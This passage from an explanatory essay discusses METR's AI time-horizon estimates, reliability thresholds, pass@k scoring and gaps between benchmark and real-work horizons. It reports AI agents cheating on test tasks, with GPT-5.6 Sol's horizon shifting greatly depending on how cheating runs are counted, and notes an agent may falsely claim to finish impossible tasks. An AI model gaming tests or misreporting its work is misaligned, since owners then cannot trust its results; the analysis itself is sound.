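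The 95% horizons are much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming METR's curve. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. All four 95% horizons fall in that range, so a small change in the required success rate could move a horizon from one end of it to the other. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks would greatly affect it.

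METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, although no model matched people on work that required judgment. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models, Astra could complete tasks of 4 to 10 hours with 80% reliability.

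Cheating makes some time horizons hard to interpret. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The 11-hour figure is the most relevant to an owner who won't check the result, because an agent that games a test hasn't done the work.

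Horizons may be far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the same models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His other ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

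Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which could account for much of the gap. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam would then be comparing an 80% benchmark horizon with something close to a 95% horizon, which is 5 to 14 times shorter for the models in the table. The owner of an unsupervised agent still has to allow for impossible tasks, because the agent may claim to have completed one.

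### Capability at any price

Some people who follow AI progress argue that benchmarks should measure capability, however much computation it takes, so a score obtained with many parallel attempts is a valid measure of progress. They also argue that published comparisons have never held cost equal and that future systems will have different software around the model, so restricting tests to today's standard harness would be arbitrary.

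Pass@k and selected scores are worth using in forecasts because a newer model may soon come close to the same score without selection, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. But someone deciding today whether an agent may issue refunds overnight can't rely on a later model's single-attempt score or on the current model's best result from a hundred attempts.

In METR's data, the 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and the 80% horizon has followed a similar trend. Since the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, it must double two to three and a half times to reach the current 50% horizon. If the trend continues, agents should reach 80% reliability in roughly 9 to 14 months on tasks that the best agents now complete half the time.

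The wait could be longer for real work. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, but they are a reason not to schedule unsupervised work based on the benchmark trend alone.
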